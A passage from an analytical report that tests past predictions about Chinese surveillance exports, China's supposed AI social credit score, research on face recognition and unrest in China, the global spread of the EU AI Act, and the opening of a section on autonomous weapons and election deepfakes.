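The claim that Chinese tools make governments more repressive is therefore partly supported. They probably make autocracies moderately more repressive, but the effect is unproven in democracies. Greater repression also doesn't show that buyers end up with anything like China's own system.

### What the tools did in practice

The best-known case is in Uganda, where in 2018 the police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a singer who had become President Yoweri Museveni's main rival. According to press investigations that Carter and Carter cite, Huawei engineers who shared an office with the police helped them read Wine's encrypted messages and track his movements. Huawei staff reportedly gave similar help against journalists in Zambia. These cases fit the warning better than the statistics do, but they involve helping police break into phones,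 which doesn't require a camera network.

Huawei's networks often include devices that inspect internet traffic and can block parts of it. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries, and have found evidence that they are used for censorship in at least 18 of them. Venezuela's "fatherland card" may come closest to copying China's system. The Chinese company ZTE helped build this identity card, which records citizens' voting, party membership, finances and medical history.

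China's own censorship works largely because Beijing can order Chinese companies to delete posts. Most other autocracies lack that control because their citizens use Facebook and other Western services, which usually refuse such orders. That may explain why internet shutdowns increased more than anything else the Huawei study measured. A government that can't make Facebook remove a video can still cut off the whole network, which Beijing itself rarely does. Some governments have also bought surveillance systems and then struggled to use them.

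Democratic institutions have sometimes stopped the abuse. In Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects, the president quietly set up a unit in 2018 that collected citizens' confidential data. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, several officials resigned, and the president closed the unit. In early 2019, Prasso reported that Zambia was spending $1 billion on Chinese telecoms, broadcasting and surveillance equipment, and that activists feared for its democracy under President Edgar Lungu. The equipment may have hurt journalists, but Lungu still lost an election in August 2021 and left office.

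### Do Safe Cities cut crime?

Huawei sells these systems as a way to fight crime, but its evidence is poor. One presentation that CSIS examined described an unnamed "XX Safe City" where violent crime fell by 15 per cent and citizens' satisfaction rose from 60.2 to 98.3 per cent, without giving a period or source. In Kenya, Huawei said that crime fell by 46 per cent in 2015 in the areas its system covered. Kenya's police reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities where Huawei had installed equipment the year before. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras were installed.

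Huawei says the police in Lahore now solve a case in 2 days on average, down from 45. But Chilukuri and Scanlon call the smart city systems in Lahore and Islamabad ineffective.

These figures don't prove that Safe Cities cut crime, and Huawei's version of that claim did not hold up in Kenya. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, and cameras can raise the official count because the police see more of what happens. A proper test would compare similar cities with and without the system, much as Carter and Carter did with countries, but neither Huawei nor the Kenyan police did that.

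### The buyers' side of the story

Chinese officials and many buyers reply that governments choose these systems for their own reasons, and the evidence largely supports them. Huawei's equipment can be 30 per cent cheaper than its competitors', partly because of Chinese subsidies, and the Export-Import Bank of China often lends the money. Zambia's information minister told Prasso that the country was trying to take the best of the Western and Chinese models. Some officials in developing countries told Chilukuri and Scanlon, "We don't care about being listened to by the Chinese." Washington's warnings about spying have also been less persuasive since Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks revealed the scale of American surveillance.

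Western companies are in the market too. IBM, which coined the term "smart city", worked on Rio de Janeiro's operations centre, along with Oracle, Cisco and Google. The French company Thales supplied face recognition software to São Paulo's civil police and Brazil's federal police, who use it with Hikvision and Dahua cameras. A São Paulo company that Chilukuri and Scanlon visited sells surveillance cameras with Chinese hardware, American chips and American AI software.

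The reply explains why governments buy, but the seller may still share the blame. A government that wants to spy on its opponents may be unable to without a cheap loan and engineers willing to help. If an autocrat who couldn't buy from Huawei would buy something similar elsewhere, though, blocking Huawei would move the business without reducing repression. To find out, researchers would have to compare autocracies that bought from Huawei with autocracies that bought similar equipment from, say, Ericsson or Nokia. The Huawei study compares buyers with everyone else, so it can't show whether buying from Huawei in particular made a difference.

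### Can buyers leave?

Jonathan Hillman, who ran the CSIS project that counted the 73 agreements, argued in The Wire China's *Jonathan Hillman on the Digital Silk Roads Increasing Importance* (2021) that as China relied less on foreign technology, the world would rely more on Chinese suppliers of networks, data centres, undersea cables and satellites. Thibaut describes how this could happen. A country that buys a Chinese phone network finds it easier to add a Chinese data centre, then Chinese software that runs well on both, and each purchase makes the others more expensive to replace.

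The evidence varies widely by type of equipment. In phone networks, Huawei has 31 per cent of the world market and ZTE has 11 per cent, though these shares include their enormous home market. According to Thibaut, Huawei had built about half of Africa's 3G networks and 70 per cent of its 4G networks by 2021. The 70 per cent figure has also changed meaning as it has been repeated. Carter and Carter give it as Huawei's share of Africa's 5G network in one place and of the whole telecoms network in another.

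American companies have about 70 per cent of the world cloud computing market. American and allied companies have built more than 90 per cent of the world's undersea cable network, and three of the four main builders are American, Japanese and French. The fourth, HMN Tech, which used to belong to Huawei, has built about 7 per cent. It built nearly one in five new cables between 2020 and 2024, but the research firm TeleGeography expects its share to shrink to about 5 per cent, probably because of American pressure. Hillman's prediction has therefore failed so far for undersea cables and cloud services, and came closest to being right for phone networks.

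Individual countries have also had more room to manoeuvre than the word "dependence" suggests:

- The Philippines agreed in 2018 to let Huawei build a system of 12,000 cameras with a $400 million Chinese loan. Legislators objected on grounds of privacy and security, and the government cancelled the project in 2022. It had not yet become reliant on the system, so this shows only that a country can back out early.
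- Vietnam told its agencies and companies to reduce their reliance on Chinese equipment after hackers took over screens at its two main airports in 2016 to broadcast Chinese claims to the South China Sea.
- Zimbabwe asked the Chinese company CloudWalk for a discount on a face recognition system when it learned that its citizens' faces would help train the company's software. Prasso reported in 2019 that the deal had stalled and that Hikvision had made a rival offer. Chilukuri and Scanlon describe the same deal as done. Either way Zimbabwe was bargaining, though mainly between one Chinese supplier and another.
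- Indonesia, the largest recipient in the Huawei study, has also brought in American companies. IBM and Google worked on Jakarta's smart city programme, and the US government paid for a pilot of seven American companies' technology in the planned new capital.

Countries that have built a Huawei network find it harder to switch suppliers. Germany, Japan, France and Britain have restricted Huawei in their 5G networks, but by 2025 only 17 countries had banned Huawei or ZTE completely, and some of those let existing contracts continue. A country that can't afford to replace its equipment will keep needing Huawei's spare parts, software updates and engineers.

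The political version of the claim is that Beijing could use this need to win political concessions. American chip controls show that a government can exploit another country's reliance on its technology, but there is no well-documented case of Beijing threatening to switch off a customer's phone network. According to Chilukuri and Scanlon, an American supplier made a similar threat in March 2025, when Elon Musk threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to his Starlink satellites during a dispute over minerals.

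Beijing could have less visible influence. Countries that get Chinese infrastructure and loans tend to agree with China more often in foreign policy. But Huawei projects go disproportionately to countries that already receive Chinese aid, so these countries may have been friendly with China before they got the equipment. The link between using Chinese technology and agreeing with Beijing can also be loose. Thibaut lists Vietnam among the states whose positions on AI governance are close to China's, even though Vietnam has tried to use less Chinese technology.

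Espionage is a more concrete risk. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Ethiopia had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied it, and the African Union first accused China of spying, then backed down. If the report was right, Beijing gained information from a building it had paid for. Spying of this kind doesn't require the customer to be dependent.

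The claim that buyers become dependent partly held up for phone networks in poorer countries. The claim that this dependence gives Beijing political control is too vague to test, because the people who make it rarely specify what Beijing could force a buyer to do. A better test of dependence will come when today's 4G and 5G equipment wears out and countries choose suppliers for 6G, which companies expect to start selling in the early 2030s. Governments in Africa and Asia are probably locked in if they stay with Huawei even when a competitor offers similar equipment on better terms, but staying only because Huawei is still the cheapest would not show dependence.

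## Did China use AI to score every citizen?

China never built an AI system that gives each citizen a score. Its "social credit system", which many people in the West expected to do this by 2020, consists mostly of blacklists and business records and uses very little AI. There is much better evidence that Chinese police buy face recognition software after local unrest, and that the software seems to reduce later unrest.

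### How the score became famous

In June 2014 the State Council announced that China would have a social credit system by 2020. According to China Daily (2014), it would assess both individuals and government agencies, and officials would file people by identity card number so that agencies could share records on them. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), an American magazine, relayed a *Wired UK* story that the government would start rating its citizens' "trustworthiness" in 2020.

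In October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence warned in *On the Administration's Policy toward China* that China's rulers aimed to have "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life" by 2020. He called it the "Social Credit Score".

Pence described the score without mentioning AI, but the financier George Soros (2019) did mention it in *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*. He said that China would put all the available information about a person into one database, and that algorithms would then determine whether the person threatened the one-party state. He added that the system was "not yet fully operational". Together, these versions amount to the claim that an AI system would give every citizen one score by 2020, and that the score would govern daily life.

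### What the State Council planned

The State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014) cites unsafe food, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic fraud as problems. It calls for every agency to record who has broken its rules and to share the records, so that someone who cheats one agency will have trouble with all of them. People who broke trust were to "meet with difficulty at every step". Much of the text deals with businesses, sector by sector, from fireworks makers to advertisers.

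The fear of a citizen score had some basis, though. The officials also wanted credit records for every individual in the country and a "credit rank" for members of certain professions, including lawyers, teachers, journalists and tour guides. They proposed to rank internet users by their behaviour online and to blacklist people who spread rumours. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, concluded that an all-encompassing scoring system was never part of the plan. That is right about a single score, but a worried reader could easily have mistaken the separate rankings for one.

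### Four schemes, one name

Journalists and officials then ran together several schemes that had little to do with each other.

| Scheme | Who runs it | Whom it covers | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court blacklist | The courts, since 2013 | People and companies that ignore a court judgment | Stops them from flying and making other expensive purchases |
| Compliance files | Government regulators | Mostly businesses | Let agencies, banks and customers look up penalties |
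| Points schemes | Some cities | Their own residents | Reward good deeds and deduct points for offences |
| Sesame Credit | Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate, since 2015 | Customers who sign up | Lets people with high scores skip deposits |

The court blacklist affects individuals the most. According to *China's Social Credit System in 2025*, a guide from the marketing consultancy ChoZan, the limits on travel and luxury spending last until people settle their debts or fines. By the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. The blacklist is a harsh way to collect debts, but it relies on court rulings and a list of names, not on an algorithm that judges people's character.

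The points schemes looked most like the popular picture. Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, tried one in 2010, and state newspapers compared it to the "good citizen" certificates that Japanese occupiers had issued during the war. Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong, later started each resident with 1,000 points. A traffic ticket took off 5 points, an award for heroism added 30, and people with high scores got discounts on winter heating. SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a summary of research from a Stanford centre, counts only 19 cities out of about 330 with such systems.

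Ant's Sesame Credit did use an algorithm to give each user a score between 350 and 950, but it was a commercial product that people chose to join. In 2017 the central bank declined to license Ant and seven other companies to run personal credit reporting. Ant lowered the scores of people on the court blacklist, which made Sesame Credit look like part of the state system.

Almost every element of the myth was true of some policy or product. Combining the courts' travel bans, Rongcheng's points, Ant's algorithm and the State Council's deadline gives the system that Pence and Soros described.

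### How much AI was there?

Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer at Yale who translates Chinese laws, was correcting press exaggerations by January 2018, according to China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China's Social Credit System* (2018). Jamie Horsley answered Pence within weeks in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, which traced part of the confusion to translators who had turned the Chinese term for credit reporting into "scoring". People who repeated the claim in 2015 had some excuse, but by the time Soros spoke, anyone who checked could have found that it was wrong.

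Later research made the system look even more ordinary. In Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!*, Daum described it as mostly a central pool of administrative records, and another expert mentioned apps that show shoppers at wholesale markets whether a stallholder has broken the rules. In MERICS's *China's social credit score*, Vincent Brussee wrote that the real system was fragmented, barely digital and aimed mainly at businesses, unlike the algorithm fed by AI cameras across the country that commentators imagined.

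Brussee added in *China's digital paradox* that people and simple software did almost all the work. He noted that the European Commission had proposed banning public authorities from using AI for social scoring, apparently with China in mind. The myth therefore seems to have influenced European law, though a ban can be sensible even if the example behind it is wrong.

### The law in 2025 and 2026

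Beijing restrained local officials in the years after 2020. In December 2020 the State Council told agencies that they could record and punish people's conduct only where a law or a central policy provided for it. MERICS found that cities had either dropped the points schemes that went beyond the law or made them voluntary. Adam Knight, a researcher at Leiden University, told The Wire China (2023) that China was in a "post-social credit era".

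The system itself carried on, mainly as a tool for regulating markets. In March 2025 the party and the State Council published 23 measures to unify its rules. They covered every type of entity, including individuals, but Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) noted they still didn't set up universal scoring. A few days later an official said the national platform held 80.7 billion records on 180 million business entities, according to Xinhua's *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025). That is about 450 records each. Most Chinese business entities are tiny firms run by one person or a family, so the files do cover many individuals, but as traders.

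A draft social credit law appeared in November 2022. The legislature still hadn't passed it by mid-January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. The system has therefore operated for more than a decade without a general law on what agencies may record or how people can challenge it, which is a better reason to criticise the system than the claim that it scores every citizen.

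China had no single score for its citizens in 2020 or later, and hardly any AI was involved. Chinese agencies do, however, share records of misconduct and use them to restrict what people can do.

### Does AI help autocrats at home?

The score was a vivid example of a wider claim that AI favors authoritarian governments. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *The Atlantic* in 2018 that trying to gather all information in one place used to be a weakness of dictatorships, because no central office could process it, but that AI might turn it into an advantage. Soros said that AI gives authoritarian regimes an "inherent advantage" over open societies, because it is useful to those regimes and a mortal threat to open societies.

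The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the study of police video and face recognition companies. It counts 9,267 episodes of unrest in news reports about China from 2014 to 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. *AI-tocracy* matches these episodes to police contracts with face recognition companies in each prefecture, the level of government below a province.

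Police bought more of the software in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much prefectures and quarters normally differ), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Based on the paper's averages, roughly 18 extra episodes of unrest in a quarter led to about 0.7 extra contracts, compared with a typical 1.7. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

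A booming city might have both more unrest and a richer police force, so the economists used the weather to isolate differences in unrest that had an unrelated cause. Thunder or heavy rain can keep people at home on a day when others elsewhere in China are protesting, but it shouldn't affect a police budget. This method nearly doubled the estimated effect, to 0.38. But the calculation splits the data at random, and the median result across 100 different splits was only 0.24, so the smaller estimate is safer.

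### Did the software work?

It would be misleading to compare unrest in places with and without the software, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it where police had already bought a lot of AI. Leaving out the smaller terms, their result is

U = 0.918 W − 0.227 W × A

U is unrest, W is how favourable the weather was to it, and A is the amount of AI the police had bought by the previous quarter, all in standard deviations from the average. One unit of favourable weather raises unrest by 0.918 where A is 0 and by 0.691, about a quarter less, where A is 1. The margin of error for that reduction runs from almost nothing to about a half.

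Two comparisons make the result more convincing. Cameras without face recognition didn't reduce the effect of the weather, but cameras combined with face recognition cut it by more than half. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just a sign of well-run local government.

The software made surges of unrest smaller, but in ordinary weather places with more of it had hardly less unrest than others. Places with plenty of both AI and cameras had more unrest in ordinary weather, probably because the police had bought the equipment in response to unrest. Beraja and colleagues say that AI is not the main reason for China's stability. They also found that the contracts helped the companies, which released about 49 per cent more software within two years of a first contract that followed unrest.

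### What older surveillance did

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) suggests why better information matters to a dictator. A government that can't tell its committed opponents from people with mild complaints has to keep everyone content, for example with pensions and hospitals. If it can identify the committed opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a police project that began with population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005 and roughly 280 finished later. After 2005, counties in the early group spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others, depending on the statistical model. The lower figure comes from the model that allows for past spending. The early group's welfare spending also grew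 more slowly. The early finishers had won awards for their work on the project, so their police may already have been unusually ambitious.

The second stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Xu counted political detentions in a US congressional commission's database and found about 0.095 more a year in each pilot county, compared with an average of 0.13. That is a rise of about 73 per cent, though Xu calls it almost a doubling. Across all the pilot counties, it is about 60 extra recorded detentions a year, but many detentions never get into the database.

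This research covers 1994 to 2017, so it is mostly about databases and ordinary cameras. It also shows that some of the travel restrictions people attributed to social credit had a political purpose. If the police had blacklisted someone for petitioning the authorities, and that person booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

### An algorithm that did judge people

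In the western region of Xinjiang, the police built a system much closer to what Soros described. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flagged people as suspicious. According to classified documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

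The platform gave no score to the whole population and had nothing to do with social credit. Daum argued on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, that people shouldn't use social credit as a stand-in for everything the Chinese government does with data. Someone who treats them as the same may learn that the score is a myth and wrongly conclude that the stories of algorithmic repression in Xinjiang are myths too.

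### How large is the advantage?

Surveillance hasn't given the Chinese government the "total control" that Soros feared. In November 2022 people in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities full of cameras protested against Covid restrictions, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. The police used phone data and face recognition to find many of them afterwards. But the government lifted most of the restrictions within two weeks, so the protests may well have had some effect.

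The effects may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that monitoring makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they watch themselves and one another, but that they gradually get used to being monitored. In Xu's data, the gap in detentions between pilot counties and others had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. These two explanations would have very different implications for the regime's future.

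The claim that AI helps autocrats at home partly held up. The evidence supports the view that face recognition moderately reduced unrest in one country, China, which already had a large and capable police force. Soros's stronger claim, that AI favours autocracies over democracies, is too vague to test because he never said how to measure the advantage. The Chinese studies can't settle it either, since they include no democracies. Police in democracies also use face recognition, and the law professor Matthew Tokson worries in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025) that it could make those countries more authoritarian.

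## Did Europe's AI rules become the world's rules?

Supporters of the European Union's AI Act expected companies and governments elsewhere to adopt its rules, which would give Europe influence over AI even without the best models. Most of those companies and governments haven't adopted them. Several of the largest American developers have signed an EU code of practice, and legislators in many countries now use the Act's vocabulary. But few countries have passed a similar law, and those that have mostly chose weaker versions.

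### Two ways for a rule to travel

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article. The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, so few multinational companies can afford to leave its market. If they have to follow strict rules there, they may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. The EU can then set global standards without persuading another government or signing a treaty.

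Rules can also spread when foreign legislatures copy them. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call the company route "de facto" and the legislative route "de jure", and list what makes each more likely. For companies, a lot depends on the cost of keeping two versions. In simplified form, a company will use the EU version everywhere if

F > c × N

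where F is the yearly cost of maintaining a separate version for the rest of the world, c is the extra cost of serving one non-EU customer under EU rules, and N is the number of those customers. If F is $10 million and N is 100 million, the company will apply the EU rule worldwide as long as it costs less than 10 cents per customer. A safety test that a developer runs once per model adds nothing per customer, so it should spread easily. A rule that a person must check every automated decision costs money each time, and a company has good reason to keep it in Europe.

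### What people forecast

In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for a "GDPR for AI". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018 and which many countries had imitated. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to *The EU AI Act Will Have Global Impact*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, EU lawmakers gave the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, as a reason to pass the act quickly. Brookings expected only a limited effect.

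Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both routes to work for parts of the Act. They thought companies would sell EU-compliant medical devices, legal software and some worker-management systems abroad, but were less confident about credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also thought the Act was more likely to influence Chinese law than American law. When the Act passed in 2024, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, said it "can set a global standard" (quoted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). The word "can" makes that claim too vague to test. Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast is easier to judge because they named products and types of rule.

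### What the Act requires, and when

The Act bans some uses of AI and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, summarise their training data and respect EU copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Meta's largest Llama 3 model exceeded that threshold, while DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

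The dates below come from the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, except the original deadlines, which come from the Act itself.

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
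| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children |
| 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The EU made the changes in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Parliament and the Council adopted on 29 May 2026. One reason for the delay was that companies had no technical standards to follow. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU gave itself more time without fixing a law that demands too much of high-risk systems.

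The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

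### Do companies follow it everywhere?

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed within weeks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

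That is a good result for Brussels, since the signatories include the three companies with the strongest public models. But companies signed to satisfy a European law in Europe, so their signatures don't show that they treat customers elsewhere the same way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both sides. One side says AI rules are easy to split by market, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to Europeans. The other says the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market is expensive, so the measures become a worldwide minimum for the companies that signed. Both could be right about different parts of the Act, and the formula above suggests they are.

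It is harder to tell how much of this safety work Brussels caused. In July 2026, OpenAI explained how its safety practices match the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But OpenAI and Anthropic had both published plans for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the Act passed, and those plans were much like what the code calls for. California has also required the largest developers to publish safety plans since January 2026. So the fact that these companies test their models everywhere is only weak evidence of a Brussels effect.

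Supporters of the Act put more weight on a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey, which found that 47 per cent of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures are based outside the EU. But few of the companies surveyed cite it. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 13 per cent of the 2,973 companies in the survey had an AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of those cited the Act. That makes about 205 companies, of which about 96, or 3 per cent of the sample, are outside the EU. Citing a law is also much easier than obeying it. The foundation itself called the effect "not yet broad-based".

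*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers around the world still used the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, while only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the AI Act. The comparison somewhat favors the GDPR, because privacy policies are where readers would expect to find it.

Some companies instead delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in most of the world in May 2023 but not in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and released them the next spring. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its image-handling Llama models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulators. These cases show that a software company can serve Europe differently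 from everywhere else at little cost, which is a problem for Bradford's argument. They don't show that the AI Act drives products away, because the obstacle in all three was mainly another EU law.

The claim that companies would apply the Act's rules worldwide partly held up for general-purpose models. It is too early to judge for high-risk systems, where Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect, because the rules for those systems don't start until December 2027.

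### Who copied the law?

The legislative route has been less successful. The table covers some of the main cases, drawing on Schwab and colleagues' survey, which ended on 30 July 2026, and on *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA.

| Place | What it borrowed | What it changed or left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | Duties based on risk, transparency rules, a test for very capable models | No inspection before launch and no list of bans; fines of at most 30 million won (about €21,000) |
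| Japan | Shared principles | No binding duties; its 2025 AI law has no penalties |
| Brazil | Levels of risk, in a bill the Senate passed in 2024 | Industry pressure weakened it, and it was still not law |
| Vietnam | Levels of risk, in a law passed in December 2025 | Three levels instead of four; a state fund to develop AI |
| Canada | A similar bill | The bill died in January 2025 |
| California | Safety plans and incident reports for frontier models | Covers only catastrophic risk, and models above 10²⁶ calculations |

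Colorado came closer to the European approach than California did with a 2024 law on high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, but then postponed its start. Norway is adopting the whole Act, but it belongs to the EU's single market and has to take on most of the market's laws, so its adoption is little evidence of the Act's appeal. Switzerland and Britain considered the European approach and chose narrower rules. Bills in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would put strict duties on developers, and none had passed by 30 July. China had its own binding rules for chatbots a year before the AI Act became law, so the forecast that it would adopt the European approach more readily than the United States would did not come true for general AI law.

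Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 places without a frontier developer, including the EU. Seventeen had at least one official definition of general-purpose AI or something close to it, but only 22 per cent of the provisions found were in binding law. No place outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The survey took some of its categories from the AI Act, which would tend to exaggerate how closely other countries resemble Europe, so the limited resemblance it found is quite convincing.

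Few countries have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA blames the Act's complexity and the cost of checks before launch, which is hardest on small companies. *Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, gives another reason. The Act leaves out many harms, such as cyberattacks and monopoly power, because other EU laws already dealt with them. A country that copied only the AI Act would copy those gaps too, and few countries want to import the rest of EU law. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), critics in poorer countries also worry about rules that their regulators can't afford to enforce.

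The claim that other legislatures would adopt the Act as a global standard has been wrong so far. The weaker claim that parts of it would spread was partly right, mainly about its vocabulary and its idea of sorting AI uses by risk.

### American pressure

The US government has tried to stop the Act from spreading and to weaken it in Europe. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and platform laws hurt American companies. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, wrote that observers partly attributed the delay to pressure from the Trump administration and technology companies.

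American pressure probably contributed to the delays, but it doesn't explain very well which rules the EU delayed. The Omnibus postponed the rules on hiring and medical devices, where the standards were missing, but kept the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also added a ban. European companies had asked for a pause too.

*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that American companies carry most of the Act's burden while Chinese companies spend their money on research, because American chatbots get more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03 per cent. Fines can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for banned practices and 3 per cent for general-purpose models. For Microsoft, with revenue of $281.7 billion, the maximums would be nearly $20 billion and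 about $8.5 billion. The first is more than the $13 billion a year it expected from AI. Nagrath doesn't estimate what compliance costs, however, and the maximum fine is a poor guide to it. Chinese developers would face the same rules if more Europeans used their chatbots.

The United States is also offering a rival model. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House agreement on audits and internal controls in September 2026. By November, Uuk wrote, Brussels was hoping for a global AI deal after the American midterm elections, although the Brussels effect was supposed to make that kind of negotiation unnecessary.

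### Was the GDPR a good precedent?

The GDPR spread largely for reasons that don't apply to the AI Act. Graham Greenleaf, a scholar of privacy law, argues in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* that the GDPR spread because other countries' legislatures copied it, which is different from the market route Bradford described. They had a strong incentive to do so, because personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country whose protections the Commission judges adequate, while companies elsewhere need extra legal safeguards. Japan and South Korea both strengthened their privacy rules before the Commission gave them that approval in 2019 and 2021. The AI Act offers no such reward, and both countries chose much lighter rules for AI.

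The GDPR also had a head start, because the EU had been exporting privacy rules since its 1995 directive. By 2018, many governments already had similar laws to update. For AI, they had no similar laws to build on, and many cared more about attracting investment than regulating AI.

Companies had better reasons to follow the GDPR everywhere than the AI Act, because the GDPR made them rebuild the systems that store and process data, and running two sets is expensive. Even so, Facebook changed its terms in 2018 so that 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would no longer come under the GDPR. People who expected the AI Act to spread worldwide because the GDPR had were overestimating how consistently companies applied the GDPR outside Europe.

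The advice to hurry also looks poor. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. If the EU had passed the proposal quickly, the Act would have lacked the part that now most influences companies abroad. Even at its actual pace, the EU set deadlines for high-risk systems before anyone had written the standards, and then had to postpone those deadlines.

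## Did AI weapons and AI propaganda arrive as predicted?

In July 2015 thousands of researchers and others signed a warning that weapons able to choose their own targets were only years away and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". This has partly come true, since cheap AI guidance is now common on drones in Ukraine, though people still choose most of the targets. In early 2024 many officials and journalists expected foreign deepfakes (realistic fake images, voices or videos made with AI) to swing that year's elections. That prediction failed, and nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election in 2024, although chatbots have since proved very good at changing minds in experiments.

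### What the researchers signed

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) came out at an AI conference on 28 July 2015. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, listed 20,171 signatories, including Demis Hassabis, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter defined autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. The definition excluded drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions.

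The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible within "years, not decades". Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need materials that are hard to get, so the signatories expected every significant military power to mass-produce them, and the weapons to then reach the black market, terrorists and warlords. They also considered an arms race virtually inevitable if any major power pushed ahead, and concluded that governments should ban offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

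"Years, not decades" applies only to feasibility. The Kalashnikov forecast has no date at all.

### How autonomous is autonomous?

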